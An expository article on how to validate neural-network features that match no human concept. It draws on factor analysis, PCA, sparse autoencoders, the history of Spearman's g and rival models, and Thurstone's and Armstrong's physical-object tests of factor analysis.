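# Validating learned features that match no human concept: what factor analysis and quantitative finance teach

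## Factors, features and the problem of checking them without labels

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among many measured variables by a smaller number of unmeasured ones, called factors. The psychologist Charles Spearman began it in 1904 with schoolchildren's grades, and researchers in finance, biology and other fields later adopted it. A factor can only be inferred, not measured directly, so anyone who proposes one has to argue that it is more than an artifact of the calculation.

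People who study neural networks now have a similar problem. A network's internal activity on each input is a set of long lists of numbers, which researchers search for features, meaning directions or single units that each seem to represent one thing. They usually check a feature by matching it to something people already have a word for. But some networks work on material for which people have few concepts, such as the signals of a neutrino detector or fragments of DNA in blood, and a feature of such a network may match none. This unnamed feature could be a discovery, or it could be an artefact of the method, the sampling or the data collection, with no counterpart in the thing under study.

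### One factor behind six tests

Suppose the same pupils sit six tests, V1 to V6, and every pair of tests correlates, from 0.72 for V1 and V2 down to 0.20 for V5 and V6. These numbers come from a teaching example in *Dimension reduction through factor analysis, principal components analysis and cluster analysis* (Revelle, 2025). Six weights, one for each test, reproduce all fifteen correlations. The weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their weights, so V1 and V2 correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and V5 and V6 at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The tests behave like six measurements, of varying quality, of a single hidden quantity. That quantity is called the factor, and the weights are its loadings.

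The general form is the common factor model, which Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, writes as

x = Λξ + ε

Here x is the list of measured variables, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and ξ (xi) is the list of factors, which are fewer than the variables. Λ (lambda) is the table of loadings, with a row for each variable and a column for each factor. The remainder, ε (epsilon), is the part of each variable that the factors don't account for, made up of variation specific to that variable and measurement error. The model assumes that these remainders are uncorrelated with the factors and, in its standard version, with one another.

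Those assumptions restrict how variables can correlate, as a derivation in Shalizi's textbook chapter *Factor Models* (2016) shows. If two tests share one factor, their scores are x₁ = λ₁ξ + ε₁ and x₂ = λ₂ξ + ε₂. Multiplying the two scores and averaging over pupils gives λ₁λ₂, because every term with an ε in it averages to zero and ξ² averages to 1. Two variables can therefore correlate only through factors they share. With several uncorrelated factors, the correlation is the sum of such products, one for each factor.

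A model like this can fail. Six loadings have to account for fifteen correlations, and most sets of fifteen numbers would not fit. But a good fit does not show that anything in the world corresponds to ξ, and Shalizi calls Spearman's own step from fit to existence logically fallacious. (Even exact loadings do not fix each pupil's score on the factor, a difficulty called factor indeterminacy that comes up with intelligence tests.)

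Principal component analysis (PCA) produces output that looks much like that of factor analysis, but it rests on a different idea. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, define the first principal component as the direction along which the data vary most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. PCA requires no assumption about how the data arose. In Revelle's terms, a component is a weighted sum of the variables, whereas in the factor model each variable is a weighted sum of factors.

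The difference shows in the numbers. The first component of the six tests has loadings of 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.69, 0.60 and 0.50, and their products come out too high:

| Pair of tests | Actual correlation | From one factor | From the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| V1 and V3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| V3 and V4 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| V1 and V6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
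| V5 and V6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

PCA summarizes all the variation in the tests, including the variation unique to each one. Most of V6's variation is unique, because its loading of 0.4 means that the factor accounts for only 0.4², or 16%, of its variance. When Revelle extracts a second component, it accounts for 14% of the total variance and has a loading of 0.85 on V6 and small negative loadings on all the other tests. One factor reproduces these correlations exactly, so the second component is mostly V6's unique variation. A researcher who did not know this might well name the component as if it were a factor shared by several tests.

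### How a sparse autoencoder works

Like pupils' test scores, the activity inside a neural network consists of many numbers that vary together, recorded over many inputs instead of many pupils. Researchers now commonly analyze this activity with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train to express another network's activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set.

Let h be the activity at one place in the network while it processes one input, say a word in a sentence. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the sparse autoencoder computes

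z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, on the first line, multiplies h by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a function σ, which in its simplest version replaces every negative number with zero. The result, z, is a long list of non-negative numbers, one for each latent, and most of them are zero. A latent is one unit of the sparse autoencoder, with its direction and its activation. The decoder, on the second line, builds a copy ĥ of the original activity. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and ĥ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its value in z, plus a constant. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

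Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · L_reg(z)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second penalizes activity in z, often through the sum of its entries. The coefficient α sets how much error the trainer will accept in exchange for less activity. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations. The dictionary in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once.

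The decoder equation closely resembles the factor model x = Λξ + ε, with directions in place of loadings and activations in place of factor scores, and Peeters describes the factor model as a linear autoencoder. Factor analysts look for fewer factors than variables, but a sparse autoencoder typically has many more latents than h has entries, because its users expect a network to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Without further restriction, infinitely many combinations of these directions could reconstruct the same h, so the sparsity constraint is needed to select one. Whether this selects the right one depends on the network. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that if a network's activity is a sum of a few well-separated directions at a time, and the inputs are varied enough, then no other equally economical dictionary describes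 it exactly. The theorem does not show that a given network meets these conditions.

### The usual check, and where it stops working

The loss has no term for meaning, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that the standard training measures do not directly evaluate whether features correspond to meaningful concepts. Researchers therefore add a separate check, usually against labelled examples or a written description.

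In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) checked learned features against human labels. They trained sparse autoencoders, without labels, on the activity of DINOv3, a large vision model. Then they took ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have marked the objects, and looked for the latent that best picked out each category, such as "person" or "toilet". They counted a category as found if its best latent reached an average precision of 0.3, where 1 means the latent ranks every patch showing the category above every patch that does not. By that fairly lenient standard, the basic sparse autoencoder found 26% of the categories and PCA found 8%.

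For text, a written description often replaces labels. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and proposes a description, such as "names of rivers". A scorer then tests whether the description predicts where else the latent is active.

Both procedures need a concept that a person or language model can already supply. Without one, a genuine unnamed feature gets the same low score as noise. The check can also accept spurious features. Tests on language models have shown that sparse autoencoders produce plausible-looking features even when the network's weights are random.

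It is unclear how often networks have concepts that people lack, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss a well-known possible example in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, and it went on to win. They suggest that the move may have been based on a general pattern on the board that nobody has yet identified. They also warn about features that do seem to match human concepts. Researchers once found a unit in a language model that tracked the sentiment of reviews reasonably well, and named it the "sentiment neuron". The name can lead people to assume that the unit matches the human concept even in cases nobody has checked.

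Hewitt and colleagues largely grant the objection that people can describe anything at sufficient length, even without a new word, but reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to reason with. A more basic problem for checking is that someone must understand a feature before they can write the long description.

Beattie and colleagues accept that a truly new finding has no ground truth to compare it with, so they test the method instead. They withhold concepts that people know, run the procedure, and see whether it recovers them. The ADE20K experiment is one such known-answer test. This kind of test gives some reason to trust the procedure on unfamiliar material, but it cannot validate any particular latent found there. Beattie and colleagues leave the discovery of unknown phenomena to future work.

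### Three things "real" can mean

Someone who calls a feature real may mean that it is reproducible, that the model uses it, or that it tracks a cause in the world. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another, so without labels, it matters a good deal which claim they are making.

A feature is reproducible if it recurs when somebody repeats the analysis. Gerasimov and colleagues measure this for sparse autoencoders by training many of them on the same activity, changing only the random starting point (the seed). They then count how many of the other runs contain a direction close to the feature's own (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction). A stricter test could require the feature to recur on different data or in a separately trained network.

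Finding the same feature repeatedly can be very weak evidence that it reflects something real. Dyer and Kording discuss a demonstration by the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn, who ran PCA on signals that change smoothly over time or space. The components were waves, although nothing in the data oscillated. Smoothness alone produced them, and because smoothness is nearly universal, very different datasets yield similar waves. Another laboratory would easily replicate the finding, even though the waves have no oscillating cause and there is no model that could be using them.

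A model uses a feature if its output depends on it. Ablation tests this directly by removing the feature from the network's activity and measuring what changes. A network that names birds in photographs might memorise one sparrow that somebody mislabelled as a finch. If a direction is active only for that photograph and pushes the answer towards "finch", removing it changes the answer. The model uses this direction, but it reflects a labelling error rather than a property of birds, and a network trained on new photographs would not have it. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), ablation can also miss a component that the model uses, because redundant pathways can compensate for its removal and leave behaviour unchanged.

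The remaining claim is that a feature tracks a cause, that is, it rises and falls with something outside the network. Suppose one sparse autoencoder, trained on the bird network, has a latent that follows which camera took the picture. Cameras leave traces in images, so the latent tracks something real. But the network may not use those traces to classify the bird, and other seeds may spread the same information over several latents, none of which matches this one. Gerasimov and colleagues saw something similar in artificial data they built with known features confined to a small region of the activity space. Different runs recovered the region, but individual latents did not line up with the true features from one seed to the next.

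In practice the claims do overlap, and in language models the latents that recur across seeds also tend to matter for the output. The term "causal" can still mislead. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses a careful protocol in which a latent associated with a known quantity is a "candidate", one that survives validation and matched controls is "validated", and one that also passes intervention tests is "causal". Here "causal" refers to the latent's effect on the network's later computation. The association and selectivity checks test whether the latent follows a cause in the detector, and they need a known quantity for comparison.

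### Where artefacts come from

Chance is the most familiar source of false findings. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about one test in twenty gives a positive result by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with its weights randomised. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the principal components correlated "significantly" with whether the review was favourable. A standard correction should remove such findings. According to the paper, effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a randomised network are harder to catch. Catching them requires a null model, meaning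 data or a network built to lack the structure in question.

The choice of method can also create structure, as it did with Shinn's waves and the surplus second component of the six tests. Rotation is a subtler example. Given two or more factors, an analyst can replace them with mixtures of themselves that fit the data equally well, and the data alone cannot determine which set is right. *Dead Salmons* describes this kind of ambiguity, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as the deepest problem in interpretability research. Unlike errors due to chance, it does not go away with more data of the same kind.

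The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its training data. Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on five collections of text, using two models that turn a text into a list of numbers, and compared the dictionaries in pairs. Between 26% and 59% of the features had a match. For PCA, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15%. This counts in favour of sparse autoencoders, but a large share of each dictionary was still specific to its training data. Those unmatched features may still be good ones. Peng and colleagues propose that a dictionary of limited size recovers the features most common in its own training data. If so, a good feature can be missing from another dictionary because its subject was rare in that dictionary's data.

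Confounding is the worst of these sources for anyone without labels. A confounded feature tracks something real in the data other than the object of study. *Using Principal Components Analysis to Visualize Motion and Mitigate Artifacts* gives an example from a microscope that images living cells with reflected light. In images of lung cells, the second and third principal components showed interference fringes, which are stripes produced by the optics. The fringes would presumably recur on the same instrument, and a network trained on these images might come to rely on them. So a feature can be reproducible, reflect a real cause and be used by the model, yet have nothing to do with lung cells. Microscopists recognise interference fringes on sight, but a similar artefact would be much harder to recognise in a domain without pictures or concepts, and repeating the analysis on the same data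 would only reproduce it.

Psychologists and finance researchers have argued for decades about hidden factors without known answers to check them against. In that time, they have seen which of their criteria held up on new people and in later markets. Their cases come first because how a convincing factor can turn out to be wrong is better documented in those fields than in neural network research.

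## The general factor of intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. In 1904, Spearman attributed this to a single factor, the general factor of intelligence, or g. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether g exists, and naming it has done little to settle the question.

### How Spearman inferred g

Spearman tested children at two English schools. He took the 24 oldest pupils of a village school in Berkshire and tested them one at a time in his house, measuring the smallest difference each child could detect between two tones, two weights and two shades of light. He compared the results with the teacher's ranking of the children for cleverness and with rankings for common sense from the two oldest pupils. At a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow, he tested 33 boys on pitch. He also had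 their examination ranks in four subjects and a ranking for music.

The correlations from the preparatory school are below. The pitch and music figures cover only the 22 boys who took music lessons.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
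| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, and with one exception the numbers never rise along a row or down a column. A single factor would produce this ordering, because each correlation would be the product of the two subjects' loadings, so a subject with a higher loading would correlate more strongly with the others.

Spearman later relied on a stricter check. Any four measures can be split into two pairs in three ways. If a single factor explains the correlations, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs should give the same result each time, because it equals the product of all four loadings. For classics, English, mathematics and music, the products are 0.78 × 0.51 = 0.40, 0.70 × 0.51 = 0.36 and 0.63 × 0.64 = 0.40, which is a fairly good match for so few boys.

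In 1904, however, his main argument used a different formula:

R = r_pq / √(r_pp × r_qq)

Here r_pq is the average correlation between a sensory test and an intelligence ranking, r_pp is the average correlation among the sensory tests, and r_qq is the average among the rankings. If a single factor accounts for all these correlations, the loadings in the numerator and denominator cancel and R is about 1. In the village school the three averages were 0.38, 0.25 and 0.55, which puts R slightly above 1. The result was similar in the preparatory school, where music was used as a second sensory ability. Spearman concluded that "there really exists a something" that one could provisionally call general intelligence, and that whatever the sensory tests had in common was the same thing.

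He also checked the formula on a case where he knew the answer. A man and a woman each fired repeatedly at a target made of numbered bands, aiming at the same series of numbers. The man's sets of hits correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and the man's with the woman's at 0.52. The formula correctly gave a correlation of 1.00 between the two series they aimed at. The test showed that R comes out at 1 when there is a single common source, but it could not rule out other ways of getting the same result.

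Spearman's data were weaker than his conclusion. In another group of 36 village children, pitch discrimination correlated with intelligence at −0.25, and the figure became +0.41 only after he corrected for age and measurement error. He set aside correlations of 0.13 and 0.12 from a further group, which he had tested under poor conditions. The link between the senses and intelligence has not held up well either. According to *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence*, sensory measures at Columbia University had correlated neither with one another nor with students' grades, and later studies with better instruments usually found modest to moderate correlations, far below 1.

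The positive correlations among mental tests themselves have proved much more durable. Spearman attributed them to a common "Function (or group of Functions)", and the bracketed possibility that there were several functions turned out to matter. *Specific Abilities in the Workplace* recounts that he later sometimes equated g with "mental energy", a much stronger claim about what the common source is.

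### Rotation and Thurstone's several abilities

Rotation becomes a problem only when a model has more than one factor, but larger sets of tests usually need more than one. Spearman had already noticed this on a small scale when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. R fell to 0.86, so each language had something the other did not share.

Some short algebra shows why rotated factors fit equally well. Start from the factor model x = Λξ + ε with uncorrelated factors, and let H be any rotation, meaning a square table of numbers for which HHᵀ = I (multiplying it by its own transpose changes nothing). Then

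x = Λξ + ε = ΛHHᵀξ + ε = (ΛH)(Hᵀξ) + ε

The new loadings are ΛH, and the new factors are Hᵀξ, which are mixtures of the old factors. The common factors contribute ΛΛᵀ to the correlations. Since (ΛH)(ΛH)ᵀ = ΛHHᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, the rotated loadings and factors reproduce the same correlations.

Suppose that three verbal tests and three number tests fit two factors. One analyst reports a general factor G and a factor D that separates verbal from numerical skill. Another reports a verbal factor V and a number factor N:

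| | G | D | V | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Each number test | 0.71 | −0.42 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Suppose one analyst describes children's test scores with a general factor, G, and a factor D that contrasts verbal with number ability. A second analyst uses a verbal factor, V = (G + D)/√2, and a number factor, N = (G − D)/√2. Both descriptions give a correlation of 0.68 between two verbal tests and 0.32 between a verbal test and a number test. Yet the first analyst would tell a school that children differ mostly in general intelligence, and the second would say that they differ in two separate abilities.

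The American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone used this point to argue against g. In *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), he drew each test as an arrow, with a small angle between tests that correlate highly. The data determine the angles between the arrows but not the position of the axes, which are the factors. He therefore preferred to look at clusters of tests, which stay the same wherever the axes are placed. One example was a set of twenty tests that the psychologist William Brown had used to support Spearman. Thurstone found that two factors were enough and that the tests formed a verbal cluster and a perceptual one. Brown had identified the perceptual cluster with g and treated the rest as verbal ability, but Thurstone replied that it would be just as logical to call the verbal cluster g.

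He also objected to how researchers chose their tests. A set of tests will satisfy Spearman's criterion if the researcher drops any that violate it. Several sets assembled this way can each have a single factor, and a new set drawn from all of them will then need more than one factor. A fit obtained after such selection is weak evidence for g.

Thurstone accepted that mental tests all correlate positively. He pictured the arrows inside a cone and thought its central axis would be a convenient but "fictitious" summary of ability, probably with no psychological or genetic meaning. He wanted to place the axes along the edge of the cone, where negative loadings disappear. He later developed this preference into a rule called simple structure, which favours the rotation where each test loads on as few factors as possible. In the table, V and N come closer to this than G and D.

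Simple structure is a sensible rule if each real ability affects only some tests, but it tends to split a cause that affects every test into several factors. It can't be neutral evidence against g, because it disfavours general factors from the start. The sparsity constraint in a sparse autoencoder rests on a related assumption, and the learned dictionary still depends partly on the random seed.

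The rule did not get rid of g either. Thurstone later allowed factors to correlate, which makes the example even simpler. The verbal tests load 0.82 on V and nothing on N, the number tests do the reverse, and V and N correlate at 0.47. That correlation now needs explaining, and one can propose a g behind the factors instead of behind the tests. By the 1940s Thurstone himself was studying second-order factors of this sort.

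The several abilities did recur in later analyses. Holzinger and Harman (1938) reanalysed the correlations among Thurstone's 57 tests with a bi-factor model, which has one general factor plus a factor for each group of tests. Their group factors agreed closely with Thurstone's descriptions. A later set of 36 tests, taken by high-school seniors, also gave essentially the same primary factors, which is better evidence than the reanalysis because the people were new. But this agreement concerns only the group factors, and a verbal factor can be reproducible whether or not there is also a g.

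### Two versions of the same factor

Even if a single factor fits, so that rotation is not a problem, and we know the loadings exactly, g is still not fully determined. The mathematician Edwin Bidwell Wilson noticed this and tried to explain it to Spearman at a dinner at Harvard, but neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow him. Wilson then made the argument in a review of Spearman's 1927 book, *The Abilities of Man*.

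A pupil who takes six tests has six scores, but the factor model has seven unknowns for that pupil, g and six remainders. Many combinations of these unknowns would give the same six scores.

Take six tests that each load 0.5 on one factor, so that every pair correlates at 0.25. The factor accounts for 0.25 of each test's variance and the remainder for 0.75, a ratio of 1/3. Adding this ratio over the six tests gives S = 2. The squared correlation between the factor and its best estimate from the scores is then

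ρ² = S / (1 + S) = 2/3

The best estimate is simply the pupil's total score multiplied by 2/9. Its variance is 2/3, whereas the model requires the factor to have a variance of 1. To build a variable that does meet the requirement, take a quantity τ (tau) that is unrelated to the tests and has a variance of 1/3. It could come from a random number generator. The estimate plus τ has a variance of 1 and the correct correlation of 0.5 with every test, so it satisfies the model completely. So does the estimate minus τ. The two versions share the estimate and are opposite in τ, so the correlation between them is

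ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1 = 1/3

The lowest possible correlation between two admissible versions of the factor is called Guttman's index, after Louis Guttman, who proposed it in 1955. Two psychologists could agree on every loading but use different versions of the factor, and so disagree about which pupils are above average. If scores follow a normal distribution and two versions have a correlation of 1/3, 39% of the pupils who are above average on one are below average on the other.

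The index improves as the number of tests grows:

| Tests, each loading 0.5 | ρ² | Lowest correlation between two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In the 1930s the mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio showed that the undetermined part of g vanishes as the number of tests goes to infinity. Peeters proves this for models with several, possibly correlated, factors. Each added test increases S, so the variance that the scores leave undetermined, 1/(1 + S) in the one-factor case, shrinks towards zero. The loadings may be weak, but they must not approach zero as tests are added, and each factor must keep a steady share of the tests. Under these conditions, infinitely many variables are necessary and sufficient for full determinacy. Testing more people does not help, because the calculation assumes that the loadings are known.

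Peeters also points out that factors high in a hierarchy are likely to be poorly determined, since only a few lower factors represent them. This is a problem when g is modeled as a second-order factor. If g rests on four broad abilities that each load 0.7 on it, the correlation between two versions of g could be as low as 0.59, even if psychologists measured all four abilities perfectly.

People have disagreed about what indeterminacy means as well as how large it is. The statistician David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that it is ordinary uncertainty. On his view, a pupil's g is a random variable, and the test scores narrow its distribution but don't fix its value. A careful researcher therefore reports the remaining spread, which in the example is a variance of 1/3. The two versions built from τ are then different guesses about one unknown quantity.

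The psychologist Michael Maraun rejected Bartholomew's reading in 1996, in the lead article of a journal issue on the subject. Each constructed version of the factor meets every requirement of the model, so in Maraun's view the model does not single out one variable as the factor, and there may be no single quantity to be uncertain about. Both men could accept the algebra, but they differed over whether "the factor" already refers to one definite thing before anyone tries to estimate it. Bartholomew's reading assumes that it does, and a good fit cannot establish that.

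Peeters thinks that reporting the uncertainty is useful but does not remove the problem, because the best estimate still lacks the properties that the model gives the factor. Peeters's solution is to measure many more variables. With enough of them, Peeters argues, all admissible versions become practically the same, and if the model also describes adequately how the data arose, a researcher may treat the factor as real even when nobody can describe it in words. In Peeters's phrase, "if it works, it works". This rule would be attractive for unnamed features, but the condition about how the data arose is a problem because quite different processes can produce the same correlations.

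### Other causes of the same correlations

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson spent more than three decades arguing that g is unnecessary. He first made the argument in 1916 using dice, and later described the mind as a large collection of small causes that he called bonds. A bond might be a gene, a piece of information, a skill or a habit of thought. In his account, each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and two tests correlate because their selections overlap.

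Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the algebra, although as a critic of Thomson. Let there be N independent bonds that all contribute equally, and let test 1 use a proportion p₁ of them and test 2 a proportion p₂. On average the tests share p₁p₂N bonds. Their correlation is the shared variance divided by the square root of the product of their variances:

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂) = √p₁ × √p₂

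This is a product of two numbers, one for each test, as it is under a single factor, with √p in place of the loading. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds and each of six tests uses 250. Any two tests then share about 62.5 bonds and correlate at 62.5/250 = 0.25, as in the example where one factor had loadings of 0.5. A factor analyst would find g in these data, though no bond was designed to affect every test and most affect two or fewer.

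Tredoux objects that Thomson has assumed what he set out to explain. Any bond can contribute to any test, so each is already a small piece of general ability, and the proportion of bonds that a test uses is its squared loading renamed. Chance would not produce the pattern without these assumptions. Tredoux also asks how a mind could apply hundreds of independent bonds to one problem without some organisation that would make them dependent. The psychologist Arthur Jensen thought the theory too vague to falsify directly.

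These are fair criticisms of the bonds as an account of how people think, but they don't let us infer a single cause from the correlations. If Thomson's model is mathematically the same as Spearman's, as Tredoux argues, the correlations support both equally. Thomson suggested that a factor might be no more real than an average or an index of the cost of living. Such an index is useful and anyone can recompute it, but it does not cause the prices it summarizes.

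Adding more tests would not show whether g is a single cause. With enough tests, each drawing on its own random selection of bonds, the estimate of g would converge on a person's total supply of bonds. Guttman's index would approach 1 because that total is well determined, but the total would still be a sum of many separate causes.

Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed a different rival in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. They adapted equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. In their model, called mutualism, each ability grows towards its own limit, and growth in one ability helps the others. A larger vocabulary, for instance, might make it easier to follow a lesson in reasoning. When growth stops, each ability has reached

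xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

where Kᵢ is the ability's own limit and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The limits can be entirely uncorrelated, so that at the outset there is nothing general about the child at all. Suppose there are six abilities whose limits vary independently and equally from child to child, and that each helps every other with a strength of 0.076. Solving the six equations gives a correlation of 0.25 between every pair.

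A common cause, overlapping bonds and mutual help therefore produce the same fifteen correlations in this example. A perfect fit to a one-factor model would be consistent with all three explanations, no matter how many children were tested.

### The evidence for g, and what could separate the models

Critics sometimes quote the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* says that Boring meant this only as a starting point for discussing the tests, before the research findings came in. The strongest evidence for g comes from outside any single set of tests.

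In *Just One g*, Wendy Johnson and colleagues (2004) addressed what amounts to Thurstone's complaint that the general factor changes with the tests. They studied 436 adults who had taken three test batteries, which different people had built on different ideas of intelligence. The general factors from the three batteries correlated with one another at 0.99 or 1.00. So g does not seem to depend much on the choice of tests, provided the tests are varied. It also predicts outcomes that mental testers don't control. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found that a general factor from tests at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from national examinations at 16.

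This is strong evidence that g is reproducible and predicts later results, but it is less useful for deciding what g is. Two varied batteries would also agree under Thomson's model, because both would estimate each person's total number of bonds, and a child with many bonds at 11 would presumably do well at 16. Mutualism is also compatible with these results.

To separate the models, researchers need to change something and see what else moves. Thurstone proposed such a study in 1934, when he suggested training people in one ability and relating any improvement in the others to the known correlations. In the example with six tests, the models give different predictions:

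- If there is a single cause and training improves only what is peculiar to one test, the other five scores should stay where they are.
- If training strengthens the bonds behind one test, each of the others should gain about a quarter as much, because it shares about a quarter of those bonds.
- Under mutualism, raising the limit of one ability should eventually lift each of the others by about 0.11 points for every point that the trained ability gains.

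The predictions depend on what training changes. Someone who learns a trick for one kind of puzzle may not have improved any ability, and then every model predicts no transfer. Daniel Simons and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on brain-training programs and found little evidence that practice improves performance on distantly related tasks. This fits a single cause better than abilities that strongly improve one another, but it would also happen if the programs mostly taught tricks.

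Other interventions could test g more directly. A drug or genetic variant that acted only through g would change scores on every test in proportion to the test's loading on g. One that changed vocabulary scores but not reasoning scores would not be acting through g. If most known influences behaved like that, it would seem unlikely that g is a single cause.

Repeated measurements during childhood and adolescence can also help, because mutualism makes predictions about the order of events. Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested the vocabulary and reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Participants who started with a higher score in either ability gained more in the other. A model with this coupling fitted better than one in which a single general factor drove the changes. The study was observational, though, so better schooling or some other shared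 influence could have contributed to both gains.

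## The Big Five personality factors

The dispute over g is hard to settle partly because nobody knows the true structure of the mind. Psychologists have therefore tested factor analysis on physical objects, whose dimensions anyone can measure with a ruler. It recovered the right dimensions in one test, but in the other a routine analysis produced too few, which were still given plausible names. Both results matter for the Big Five, the best-known set of personality factors, because they also came from factor analysis.

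### Thurstone's boxes

In 1940 Thurstone made up data for 20 boxes, each with a length x, a width y and a height z. He then replaced these dimensions with 20 quantities calculated from them, which R Documentation's *Factor Pattern and Factor Correlations for Thurstone's 20 hypothetical box attributes* lists. Nine depend on only one dimension (x², log x and eˣ, and the same for y and z). The others mix two or three dimensions, such as the area xy, the perimeter 2y + 2z and the volume xyz.

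Thurstone (1944), in *Second-Order Factors*, describes treating each quantity as a test score of unknown composition. The correlations gave three factors. As first extracted, they matched none of the dimensions, but rotation to simple structure turned them into length, width and height. These are six of the twenty rows from a later solution, which Revelle (2024) reproduced to check some rotation software:

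| Quantity | Length factor | Width factor | Height factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| log y | −0.04 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| eᶻ | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| xy | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| 2y + 2z | −0.02 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| xyz | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

In this later solution, the analyst told the software where 27 of the loadings should be close to zero, so the recovery was not blind. Thurstone had no such list, but he had chosen quantities that suited his rule, simple structure. Nine of them each depended on a single dimension, which gave the rotation many zeros to find. If every quantity had mixed all three dimensions, the rotation would have had few zeros to find.

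The three factors were correlated, since a long box also tends to be wide and high. Thurstone could account for these correlations with a second-order factor he called size. Size can be calculated from the three dimensions, so it is not a fourth one. He also pointed out that one could describe the same boxes by their volume and two ratios, x/y and x/z. So even here, length, width and height are the "true" answer partly because he built the data from them.

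Thurstone's laboratory later measured 30 real boxes, and he calculated 26 quantities from the measurements. The worked example in R Documentation's *Correlation matrix for Thurstone's 26 hypothetical box attributes* runs a standard rotation, then repeats it with the variables weighted differently "to reveal the underlying factor structure", which is an easy choice to make when that structure is already known.

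### Armstrong's metal blocks

Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, invented an analyst called Tom Swift, who knows some factor analysis but no geometry, metallurgy or economics. Swift's company receives 63 rectangular blocks, seven from each of nine metals. His staff measure each block's thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. They also measure its volume, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length and internal diagonal, but these six variables can all be calculated from the first five.

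Swift runs a principal component analysis and keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance that a component accounts for, counted so that each variable contributes 1. He then rotates the components without letting them correlate. Three components account for 90.7% of the variance:

| Swift's name | Variables with loadings of at least 0.70 in size |
|---|---|
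| Compactness | Thickness −0.94, volume −0.93, surface area −0.86, width −0.74, weight −0.72, edge length −0.70 |
| Intensity | Density 0.96, cost per pound 0.92 |
| Shortness | Length −0.95, diagonal −0.88, cross-sectional area −0.74 |

Thickness, width and length separate when Swift keeps four components, but density and cost per pound stay together. When he keeps five, no variable loads highly on the fifth. A reader who knows some geometry will prefer the version with four, but Swift has no reason to. He later adds nine more properties, such as hardness and melting point, and obtains components that he names impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

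Armstrong concluded that factor analysis can help evaluate a theory stated beforehand, but that without one an analyst cannot judge the output. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blamed Swift for using components where he needed common factors, and for forcing the components to be uncorrelated. The blocks' three dimensions were correlated, because Armstrong had made every block at least as long as it was wide and at least as wide as it was thick. When Preacher and MacCallum reconstructed the data and allowed the common factors to correlate, they obtained thickness, width, length and a fourth factor that combined density with cost per pound.

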